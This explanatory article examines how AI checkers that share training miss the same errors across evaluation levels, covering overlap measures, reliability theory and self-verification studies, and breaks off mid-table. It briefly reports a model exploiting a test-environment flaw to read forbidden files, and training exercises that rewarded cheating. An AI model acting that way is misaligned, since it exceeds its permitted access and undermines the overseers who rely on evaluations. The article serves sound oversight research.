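# Shared blind spots when one AI model fills several levels of evaluation

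## What is layered AI evaluation, and why does it matter who fills the levels?

In layered AI evaluation, one AI model checks the output of another, and other models or people may then review that check. Each step of checking is a level. A model that does the checking is a checker, which research papers also call a judge, verifier or grader. The output may be an exam answer, a piece of software or the record of a long task, and the verdict may be a score or just "correct" or "incorrect". Developers use layered evaluation to compare models, label training data and look for dangerous behaviour before a release.

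The same model, or a closely related one, often fills several of the levels. If one level misses a mistake, the next may then miss it for the same reason. This shared error is unintended, unlike deliberate coordination, in which one model knowingly lets another's bad work through.

### Why models check models

Models are used as evaluators partly because collecting judgements from people is slow and expensive, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) note in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. A model can grade thousands of answers in the time a person needs for a few. The other reason is that people find it harder to spot models' mistakes as the models improve.

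Some outcomes are too hard for an unaided person to judge. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) give the examples of raw machine code, a folded protein, a corporate network, and a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem appear only later. Their solution assumes, as most layered evaluation does, that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing one. In mathematics, for example, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take an enormous amount of computation, while checking a proposed trip takes very little.

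The assumption that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one fails for a bare yes-or-no question, because judging the answer means answering the question again. Leike and colleagues reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate than to write. But a checker that has to solve the problem again will make the same errors it would have made as the solver.

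### Recursive reward modelling

The 2018 paper, written mostly at the AI company DeepMind, presents an early and influential plan for stacking such checks. The plan builds on ordinary reward modelling, in which people give feedback on the behaviour of an agent (a model that acts over many steps) and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict that feedback. The agent then learns by trial and error to do what the reward model scores highly. This method depends on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad.

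Recursive reward modelling uses earlier agents to help people evaluate later ones. A person first trains agent 1 with their own feedback. At each later step k, agent k − 1 helps the person evaluate agent k, for example by summarising large amounts of material or solving a sub-problem, and the person trains agent k with better-informed feedback. If agent k writes fantasy novels, reading every draft in full would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and people can train an assistant for it in the ordinary way.

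As the number of steps grows, the person does a smaller share of the work. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the result as a series of levels, each relying on feedback from the one below, with purely human feedback at the bottom.

Leike and colleagues left open whether errors accumulate from one level to the next. Mistakes by one agent might cause larger mistakes in the next, or training might reduce them, perhaps through ensembles, which pool the judgements of several agents. They also suggested that all the agents could share parameters, or even be copies of one agent playing opposed roles in a game. This is hard to reconcile with using ensembles, which correct errors only where their members err on different cases. An opposed role gives a copy a reason to look for flaws but doesn't help it recognise them.

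They compared the scheme to a company in which managers evaluate their staff and higher managers evaluate those managers, up to the chief executive. They argued that if every employee is very competent, the company can solve problems that no single person could even evaluate. This argument requires only competence. Employees who had all had the same excellent training would meet that condition, but they might all overlook the same things.

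### Copies, relatives and strangers

How alike two checkers are depends on how their developers made them. A model here means a large language model, a network whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights. In pretraining, developers train the network on a vast body of text, much of it from the internet and some of it generated by other models, to produce a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant using example answers, feedback and practice on tasks. Developers can make several finished models from the same base model.

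A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a design, a base model or much of their training. A copy is another run of the same trained model, possibly with a different prompt or role. The prompt is the text the model receives, both its instructions and the material it works on. If a developer prompts one copy to write a program and another to review it as a sceptical engineer, the two copies have different instructions but identical weights.

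Two copies of a model with the same prompt can give different verdicts. A model writes text one small piece at a time, and at each step it computes how probable every possible next piece is. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how often the model picks a piece other than the most probable one. Repeated runs give almost the same text when the temperature is near zero and vary more at higher settings.

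### A family that checks itself

A well-documented case comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, reports the safety tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards. In one of the main tests, an automated audit, an investigator model ran about 4,100 sessions with Mythos 5.1, using about 2,100 scenarios mostly written by people. The investigator could play the user, invent tools and their results, and rewind a conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scored each transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour, including fraud and flattery.

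The investigators were Claude Mythos 5, the previous model in the line, and a variant of it without safeguards. Mythos 5 was also the judge. When staff had nearly finished the written assessment, they gave another instance of Mythos 5 the draft and access to much of the company's internal discussion, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. The resulting review called the draft accurate, with some reservations about omissions. It ended by noting, correctly, that Mythos 5 is a different model from those being assessed, but Mythos 5 had also run the audit and scored it.

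Human experts still read hundreds of transcripts, though the assessment generated tens of thousands, and outside organisations ran their own tests. One outside partner found that Fable 5.1 had exploited a flaw in a test environment to read files it should not have accessed. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught this and other recent incidents.

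The file access is not enough to establish a shared blind spot, because it happened once in thousands of trials, in an environment the partner had built, and no judge can flag behaviour it never sees. Most of the seven possible blind spots Anthropic lists for the audit are gaps of this kind, such as thin coverage of very long tasks, of languages other than English and of several agents working together. None of the seven covers the case in which the judge has the evidence in the transcript and misreads it just as the model under test would.

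Evaluators that are too weak to find a problem can also look as if they share a blind spot. Before training, Anthropic used older Claude models to test its computer-use exercises for loopholes. Early in the training run, staff reading transcripts noticed that some exercises rewarded guessing passwords, and a fuller audit flagged around half of the exercises as open to cheating or encouraging it. Anthropic says the older models were not capable enough to find some of the loopholes, and that nobody had rechecked older exercises after the testing improved. That experience gives a developer good reason to use its strongest model at every level, even though this makes the levels more alike.

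The November system card for the next model, Mythos 5.2, again includes an automated behavioural audit, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### Chance errors and blind spots

Whether repeating a check helps depends on why the first one failed. Some errors come from chance, and repetition can reduce them. For example, if a checker catches a particular wrong answer in 70% of its runs, the majority verdict from eleven runs will catch it about 92% of the time.

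If the checker catches a wrong answer in only 30% of its runs, the majority of eleven runs will catch it about 8% of the time, so repetition makes matters worse. Taking a majority removes the random variation in a model's verdicts and leaves the verdict the model tends to give, right or wrong. A model may approve some wrong answers on every run, perhaps because its training text contained a common misconception. More runs would then produce only more approvals, which would falsely reassure anyone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy. A blind spot is a kind of case that a model consistently gets wrong.

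Post-training, a new prompt or a higher temperature might move a case out of the blind spot, but this needs to be tested. Repeating the evaluation without such changes will not move it.

### What a second and third level add

A false acceptance occurs when a checker approves a wrong output. If every level approves the same wrong output, that is a joint miss. The frequency of joint misses depends on both the checkers and how they are arranged. In a chain, checkers work in sequence, and an output gets through only if all of them approve it. In a panel, checkers assess the same output in parallel, and a rule, usually majority vote, combines their verdicts.

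Three checkers in a chain might each miss 10% of wrong outputs. If they are independent, meaning that one checker missing an output doesn't change the chance that another misses it, the second misses a tenth of what the first missed, and the third misses a tenth of what remains. The share that gets through is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is 10 of every 10,000 wrong outputs. If all three miss exactly the same outputs, the second and third catch nothing new, and 10% get through, or 1,000 of every 10,000.

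Each checker's individual record is the same in both cases. But of the outputs the first checker has missed, the second also misses 10% if their errors are independent and 100% if their misses coincide. Accuracy figures do not show this difference. Goel and colleagues point out that two models that are each right half the time may be wrong on completely different questions.

A mixed case is probably more realistic. If half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot all three share and the other half are independent, the blind spot covers 5% of wrong outputs, and the share that gets through falls as follows.

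| Levels in the chain | Independent misses | Half from a common blind spot | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 10% |

In the middle column, the second level removes nearly all the chance errors. The third barely lowers the figure, and no number of further levels would bring it below 5%. Three levels let through about fifty times as many wrong outputs as they would if their errors were independent.

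A majority-vote panel is more lenient than a chain. With the same three checkers, 2.8% of wrong outputs pass if the misses are independent, and again 10% if they coincide. The panel's advantage is that it blocks fewer correct outputs. If each checker also rejects 10% of correct outputs, independently of the others, a chain of three blocks about 27% of them and a majority panel only 2.8%.

Real checkers fall somewhere between the outer columns of the table. Researchers can measure error overlap, which is how much more often two models err on the same items than expected from their error rates alone.

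### The comparison with a bureaucracy

Human organisations also check work at several levels, and they commonly assign different sorts of people to each. A plan for a bridge may go from the engineer who drew it up to an accountant, then to a lawyer, then to an official who has seen earlier bridges run over budget. The accountant may know little about steel but has spent years learning to distrust a certain kind of estimate. A developer who uses one model at every level can prompt it to take on the same four roles, but all four draw on the same training.

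This contrast leads to the claim that a layered evaluation built from one model, or from closely related models, will miss the same error at several levels more often than a bureaucracy whose members are individually no more accurate. Goel and colleagues warn of common blind spots as developers rely more on models to supervise other models. The claim still needs testing, because human reviewers also share errors, and giving a model a new role may change its judgement more than its unchanged weights would suggest. A telling test is how often a second checker misses errors that the first one missed. If a second copy of the model does so far more often than its overall record would predict, the extra level is worth much less than it appears to be, and a checker with different training is a better choice if it doesn't show the same pattern.

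## How is error overlap measured, and how much protection does it remove?

Agreement between two checkers rises with their accuracy even when their errors are independent, so the simplest comparison, counting how often they agree, doesn't isolate shared errors. Suppose two independent models each answer 90% of questions correctly. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so their results match on 82%. Two independent models that are each right half the time match on 50%. Neither pair shares more errors than chance would produce, despite the difference in agreement.

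### Measures of overlap

Researchers can separate error overlap from accuracy in several ways, and these can give very different results for the same two models. An example shows the differences, using two models that answer the same 1,000 four-option questions and each get 100 wrong.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. With four options, models that picked among the three wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. On a second set of questions, most of which have ten options, they would agree 12.7% of the time.

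Counting only the questions both models get wrong removes most of the effect of accuracy, but also any information about how often the two models are wrong together. Two models could share only a few errors and still score 100% on this measure. The chance figure is also rather low, because many questions have one tempting wrong option that models pick even when they have nothing else in common.

Error consistency, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, measures how often two models are right or wrong on the same items, beyond what their accuracies would produce:

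error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies. In the example, it is 82%. If both models are wrong on 55 questions, both are right on 855, so observed agreement is 91% and error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the models' errors overlap as much as independent models' errors would, and a negative score means they overlap less. The measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

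The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two models' errors, with each error scored as 1 and each correct answer as 0. If p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and p₁₂ is the share of items that both models get wrong, then:

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With 55 joint errors, phi is (0.055 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.5, the same as error consistency. The two measures are always equal when the error rates are equal. Like error consistency, phi does not distinguish between different wrong answers.

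When two models have different error rates, phi cannot reach 1. If one model errs on 10% of items and the other on 5%, phi is at most 0.69, even if the weaker model errs on every item the stronger one gets wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) therefore also reports phi as a fraction of the highest value the two error rates allow.

Goel and colleagues used chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) to find that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. CAPA has the same form as error consistency, but it treats different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option. The probabilities matter because a model that gives two options 49% and 51% and a model that gives them 51% and 49% choose opposite answers, although their probabilities are almost identical.

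To compute CAPA's observed agreement, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option, adds up the products, and averages the result over all questions. This is how often the models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its probabilities. For questions with n options, the expected agreement is:

m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) / (n − 1)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. Dividing by n − 1 reflects the assumption that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A plausible wrong option therefore raises CAPA, just as it raises the rate at which the models agree when both are wrong. If there are only two options and no probabilities, CAPA reduces to error consistency.

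The table shows all the measures for the two models that are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions. CAPA is computed from their chosen answers alone.

| Measure | 10 joint errors, always the same answer | 55 joint errors, never the same answer | 55 joint errors, always the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right or both wrong | 82% | 91% | 91% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 100% | 0% | 100% |
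| Error consistency | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Phi | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| CAPA | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.52 |

The most useful measure depends on how the checker works. If the checker solves the problem itself and compares answers, it will approve a wrong answer only when it has reached the same one, so the measure needs to capture agreement on the specific answer. If the checker only approves or rejects, its only possible error on a wrong output is to approve it, so phi is sufficient.

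CAPA can be 0 even between two copies of the same model. Suppose a model gives 70% to the correct option and 10% to each of three wrong ones on every question. Its observed agreement with its copy is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, and the expected agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0. A model that puts all its probability on a single option has a CAPA of 1 with its copy. The first model's errors all come from chance if its answers are sampled, even though the copies have identical weights. A low score between copies is therefore reassuring only if the developer samples the answers.

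### What a second checker adds

For a chain of two checkers, the quantity of interest is the joint miss rate. Gorbett and colleagues obtain it by rearranging the definition of phi:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two checkers' false acceptance rates, and all quantities refer to wrong outputs only. Independent checkers would both accept a fraction p₁p₂ of these outputs, and the rest is the additional fraction accepted because the checkers' errors are correlated.

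*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average phi of 0.39 between pairs of AI judges from several model families. This is a plausible value for phi in a chain, but only a rough guide, because the average covers all items, including those where the error was to reject a correct statement. If two checkers each miss 10% of wrong outputs, a phi of 0.39 means that 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09 = 0.0451, or about 4.5%, of wrong outputs get past both, compared with 1% if the checkers are independent. The second checker catches 55% of what the first one missed, while an independent checker would catch 90%.

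Whatever the value of phi, the joint miss rate can't exceed the miss rate of the better checker. If one checker misses 10% of errors and the other misses 5%, the joint miss rate is 0.5% if their misses are independent and 5% if the weaker checker also misses everything the better one misses. The joint miss rate can therefore differ tenfold with no change in either checker's accuracy.

The formula also shows that choosing a checker for its low correlation alone can be a mistake. Suppose a developer replaces the second checker with one that has a correlation of only 0.2 with the first but misses 20% of wrong outputs. The joint miss rate is then 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 4.4%, almost exactly what it was before, because the second checker's doubled miss rate offsets the roughly halved correlation.

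### Why separately built programs fail together

Two checkers can have correlated errors without any common training. The classic argument comes from aviation software. To make flight control more reliable, engineers proposed having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each output. They hoped that versions written by teams that never spoke would fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that separate development does not guarantee independent failures.

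They imagine a large population of programs that teams might write to one specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of these programs that fail on it, which is a measure of how difficult the input is. Now draw two programs at random, each without regard to the other. On a given input they fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that arise in use gives:

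E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The term (E[θ])² is the product of the two programs' failure rates, which would be their joint failure rate if they failed independently. The variance adds to this unless every input is equally difficult. In practice some inputs are harder than others, so the programs fail together more often than that, however strictly the teams are kept apart.

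Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with a pair of coins. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. But both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly above the 0.25 that independence would give.

The effect can be far larger when failures are rare and concentrated. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a hypothetical example in which every program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, and each remaining kind of input makes between 10% and 70% of programs fail. On average, a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs and a pair fails together on 0.37%. Multiplying the individual failure rates would predict 0.0034% for the pair, which is about 110 times too low.

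One failure is evidence that the input is difficult, which makes a second failure more likely. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same missile-defence program and found that the versions failed together far too often to be independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the study with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using different models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million random tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures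 to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures to 131, from 387 for a single program.

The same reasoning applies to checkers if θ(x) is the chance that a checker misses the error in output x. For copies of one model, θ(x) is the chance that a single run misses it. If the model always gives the same verdict on a given output, θ(x) is always 0 or 1, its variance is at its maximum, and a second copy catches nothing new. If every wrong output has the same chance of being missed, the variance is zero and the copies miss errors independently.

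A positive phi alone does not show that two models share a blind spot because of their training, since some errors are hard for anyone to see. Errors that both models miss get through whatever the cause, but replacing a copy with an unrelated model will help only if those errors are easier for the new model to catch. To separate the two causes, researchers can group items by difficulty, for instance by how much people disagree about them, and test whether the models' misses still overlap within each group.

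### From two levels to three

The error rates and phi determine the joint miss rate exactly for two checkers, but Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that they do not for three or more. If three checkers each miss 10% of wrong outputs and every pair has a phi of 0.39, each pair misses 4.5% of wrong outputs together. The third checker may miss all of those outputs or none of them, so all three could miss anywhere from 0 to 4.5% together.

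To get a single figure, one has to assume something about how difficulty varies. A common choice is the beta-binomial model. Each wrong output has its own miss probability θ, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 that is fixed by its average and spread. Given θ, the checkers err independently. This is Eckhardt and Lee's model with a particular shape for the difficulty. For an average miss rate μ and correlation r, the share of wrong outputs that gets past three checkers is:

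μ × (μ(1 − r) + r) × (μ(1 − r) + 2r) / (1 + r)

If each checker misses 10% of wrong outputs (μ = 0.1) and the correlation between their errors is r = 0.39, the chance that all three miss the same wrong output is 0.1 × 0.451 × 0.605 = 0.027, or 2.7%. Three independent checkers would all miss 0.1%, so correlation multiplies the joint misses by about 27. The first checker misses 10% of wrong outputs, the second misses 45% of those, and the third misses 61% of the ones the first two missed. Each level does worse than the one before because the wrong outputs that reach it are harder to catch.

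The 2.7% depends on the choice of statistical model. Suppose instead that all the checkers share one fixed blind spot, as in the mixed case of the earlier three-level example. It covers about 4.2% of wrong outputs, and each checker independently misses 6.1% of the rest. Each checker still misses 10% overall, and the correlation is still 0.39, but now 4.2% of wrong outputs get past all three checkers. The next table compares the two assumptions with independence.

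| Arrangement | Independent | Beta-binomial, correlation 0.39 | Fixed blind spot, correlation 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chain of two | 1% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Chain of three | 0.1% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| Chain of five | 0.001% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

Under the beta-binomial model, extra levels keep reducing the share of errors that every level misses, though slowly, whereas a fixed blind spot again sets a minimum that extra levels cannot lower. Measurements on two checkers cannot distinguish between these cases, so finding out how much a third level helps requires testing three checkers on the same wrong outputs.

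Some evidence suggests that smooth statistical models like the beta-binomial underestimate how often AI models all fail together. Chen tested 67 AI models on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1%, and more elaborate versions predicted 2.3% to 2.6%. The excess suggests that there is a core of problems that every AI model gets wrong, as there would be if they shared a fixed blind spot. However, 17 problems is a small sample, and mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern. The discrepancy also grows with the number of AI models, so it may be much smaller for a chain of three.

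Reliability engineers have long used a version of the fixed blind spot called the β-factor, which is the probability that when one component fails, the others fail too from a common cause. Littlewood reports a calculation for a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail on up to 1.8% of demands. With a realistic allowance for common causes, that limit drops to less than about 0.5%.

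Littlewood doubts that β stays constant as components improve. Better engineering might remove mainly the faults that affect one component at a time, leaving the shared ones in place. Similarly, if a developer made each checker in a layered evaluation more accurate by removing chance errors, most of the joint misses would remain.

### Panels and effective votes

The case for large panels goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as voters are added. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. The same rule applies to the repeated runs of a single checker described earlier.

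Both halves of the theorem can apply within one panel, because a checker that is accurate on average may still miss certain errors more than half the time. Eckhardt and Lee show that as the panel grows, its failure rate falls towards zero on items that fewer than half of the possible checkers miss and rises towards 100% on items that more than half miss. The overall failure rate therefore approaches the share of items that most checkers miss, plus half the share on which they split evenly. In the beta-binomial example, a panel of three misses 8.1% of wrong outputs, and a panel of unlimited size would still miss about 6%.

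Correlated errors can increase the number of programs a panel needs, even when adding programs keeps improving its reliability. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on average twice in 10,000 uses, and the goal is for a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but a modest variation in difficulty raises the number to seventeen.

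A quick way to express this loss is to convert a panel into effective votes, the number of independent checkers that would carry as much information. The usual formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of checkers and r is the average phi between them. The formula comes from comparing variances. If one vote has variance v, the average of k independent votes has variance v/k. Correlation between the votes multiplies this variance by 1 + (k − 1)r, which is equivalent to having fewer independent votes.

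With r = 0.39, three checkers are worth 1.7 effective votes, ten are worth 2.2 and a hundred are worth 2.5. As the panel grows, the figure approaches a limit of 1/r, or about 2.6. The formula works best when all pairs have similar correlations. If some checkers form a tight cluster, the average correlation can hide it, so Kohli also computes a version from the full table of correlations.

Effective votes measure how much random variation remains in an average of verdicts, but they don't determine how many errors a panel misses. Both correlated examples in the table above have 1.7 effective votes for three checkers, yet the majority misses 8.1% in one and 5.2% in the other. One can estimate how much accuracy a particular panel loses to correlation by simulating independent checkers with the same individual error rates and comparing the simulated majority's accuracy with the real majority's.

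Effective votes also don't give the joint miss rate of a chain. With a fixed blind spot, that rate has a floor of 4.2%, but treating the chain as 2.6 independent checkers and raising 0.1 to that power gives a floor of roughly 0.3%. Under the beta-binomial model there is no floor, since each new level catches a little more. The fixed blind spot does more harm in a chain of three, while the beta-binomial pattern does more harm in a majority of three, so a developer can't use one overlap figure to choose between the two arrangements.

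### Methods with opposite weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the programs come from one population, with the same inputs hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop that assumption. They suppose that the project deliberately makes its teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x), and the chance that one program of each kind fails on the same input is:

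E[θ_Aθ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A covariance replaces the variance and measures whether the two difficulties rise and fall together. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the pair fails together less often than two independent programs would.

Suppose half of all wrong outputs contain arithmetic errors and the other half contain factual errors. Checker A misses 2% of the arithmetic errors and 18% of the factual ones, and checker B does the reverse, so each misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each kind of error, together they miss 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.36% of each kind. Two checkers that each miss 10% would together miss 1% if their misses were independent overall. Two checkers like A, with misses independent only within each kind, would together miss 1.64%.

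Different methods help even when the covariance is positive, as it probably is in most real cases. A mixed pair is never worse than the average of the two unmixed pairs, A with A and B with B, but it can be worse than the better of them. If B is much less reliable than A, two checkers of type A may catch more errors than one A and one B.

Littlewood and colleagues find that in a chain, where one rejection is enough, it is best to spread the checkers as evenly as possible over the available methods, if the methods are otherwise equally good. Five checkers would be split two, two and one over three methods. The rule can fail for a majority vote of three, because one can construct cases in which three different methods do worse than three programs from a single method.

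Nobody can assume a negative covariance without measuring it. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between difficulty functions from two existing experiments. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in the other experiment, which was rather contrived. Even that calculation needed 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, far more than an ordinary software project could write. The measurement is much easier for AI checkers, because a developer can run each checker hundreds of times on the same set of known wrong outputs and estimate its probability of missing each one.

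## Does a model catch the mistakes of its own copies?

A model catches some of its copies' mistakes. If one run makes a mistake by chance, a second run may get the answer right. A copy may also catch a mistake the model makes repeatedly, if checking an answer is easier for the model than producing one.

### Why a copy might succeed

Solving an equation may take several steps, but a checker only needs to put the proposed solution into the equation and see whether the two sides match. A model that solved the equation wrongly on every run could still reject its own solution this way.

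A copy also starts fresh, whereas a model that reviews its work in the same conversation still has its earlier draft in front of it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that a wrong draft harms later reasoning, often even after the model has correctly judged the draft wrong. In a number puzzle, some models partly recovered after spotting the error, but the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than with no draft. A developer can reduce this problem by giving a copy only the question and the final answer.

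*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Tsui of 14 open models. On average, the models missed 64.5% of their errors when checking their own work, but they caught the same errors when the text came from an outside source. Part of the failure therefore seems to come from the conversation rather than the weights, so a copy of the model in a new conversation should do better.

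Models can also reject wrong answers they are shown. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model assessed wrong answers that it had not produced, on 1,929 questions. The model changed the answer in 75% of cases when the wrong answer was plausible, 93% when it was clearly wrong, and 99% when it belonged to a different question. A model's own mistakes probably resemble the plausible wrong answers.

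Training can improve checking further. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after training on this task, and that the improvement extended to other models' solutions. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), corrections that followed a model's own checks fixed more answers than they spoiled. Over repeated rounds, though, the models became worse at recognising correct answers among those still under review.

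### A test on medical images

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested copies in fresh contexts, using six vision-language models and five datasets of questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions. A copy then received the image, the question and the proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct.

The copies accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers on average, from 46% for the most critical model to 92% for the most lenient. They also accepted about 81% of the correct answers, a figure calculated from the published averages. Because the copies approved correct answers only slightly more often than wrong ones, their approval added little evidence that an answer was right.

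The model Phi-4-Multimodal often approved contradictory answers. Jin and colleagues took 255 questions on which it had accepted one answer and offered it a competing one. It accepted both in 187 cases, including 63 of the 68 in which one answer was "yes" and the other "no".

Such leniency would lead a model to accept many wrong answers, no matter which model wrote them. To test whether models are especially lenient towards their own errors, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge every wrong answer from all six, without revealing which model had written it. This gave 122,364 judgements of 20,394 wrong answers. Their statistical analysis accounted for differences in how readily each checker accepted answers and in how convincing each model's errors were to all the checkers.

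All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models. The odds of acceptance, meaning the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting, were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the checker was a copy of the model that had made the error. At those ratios, a checker that accepted half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own.

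This could be a general preference for familiar answers, right or wrong. On a separate set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the models also favoured their own correct answers. The preference was on average 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, but that difference came from three of the six models, and two of the others had a stronger preference for correct answers. The test therefore gives only moderate support for a bias specific to errors. A checker would also favour its own right and wrong answers alike if it in effect solved the problem again and approved any answer that matched its own.

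### Solving the problem again

Jin and colleagues tested this explanation by hiding the proposed answer and having the model answer again from only the image and the question. When the original answer had been wrong, the new one was the same or compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. Under stricter scoring, only 125 of 1,503 new answers (8.3%) were correct. Some repetition is expected from a model with little randomness in its output, but the results show that hiding an answer does not make a copy's new answer independent of it.

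When Jin and colleagues replaced the image with a similar one, the checkers withdrew about a third of their approvals, so their errors did not come simply from ignoring the image. But they kept a similar share of mistaken approvals (66.4%) and justified ones (70.4%), so the image did not help them much to tell right from wrong. Marking the relevant part of the image did not reliably help either.

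Specific evidence worked better. In one test, five models had to judge whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. Without help, they gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts. This rose to only 57% when they received the coordinate that settled the question, and fell to 44% when they received the other coordinate, which was equally accurate but irrelevant.

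The size of these failures may not carry over to other settings. All six models are small and open-weight, and such models are weak at reading medical images. For the five models that Jin and colleagues compared, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on samples of ordinary images than on medical ones. Medical images also lack a check like substituting a solution back into an equation, so the checker has to find the same detail that the first run missed.

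### Five rounds of feedback

False acceptance can do more harm when a model uses the verdict to revise its answer. Jin and colleagues had a fresh copy of a model judge the model's current answer and send back a verdict and explanation, and the model then answered again, for five rounds.

Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the answers that started out wrong were still wrong at the end and had the checker's approval. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them. Across all 6,000 runs, feedback lowered average accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%. The wording of the feedback prompt may have contributed, since it asked for "a corrected answer" whatever the checker's verdict.

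### MirageCheck

Jin and colleagues propose a remedy, MirageCheck, that uses the same model throughout but gives each run a narrower task. It re-examines only answers that an ordinary check has accepted, as follows.

1. A fresh run answers the question without seeing the accepted answer, which produces a rival answer. If the accepted answer places a shadow in the left lung, for instance, the rival might place it in the right lung.
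2. In the Contrast stage, the model sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question that would separate them, such as "On which side is the shadow?"
3. In the Measure stage, another run sees the image and this question but neither answer. It records what it observes, and the record can no longer change.
4. In the Bind stage, a run without the image receives the recorded observation and the two answers in random order. It picks the one that the observation supports, without knowing which answer is under review. The acceptance stands only if it picks the original.

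The rival answer is used only to identify what needs checking, not as a vote. Hiding the answers during measurement prevents them from influencing the observation. When Jin and colleagues revealed them at that stage, false acceptance rose by 3.0 points.

MirageCheck lowered the average false acceptance rate to 44.8%, compared with 59.4% for the best alternative and 71.0% for ordinary self-checking. Another table in the paper puts the gain over the best alternative at 19.4 points instead of 14.6. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, improved less, from about 55% to about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

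The results on one dataset, PMC-VQA, show the cost of this stricter check and compare it with simpler ways of rejecting more answers.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
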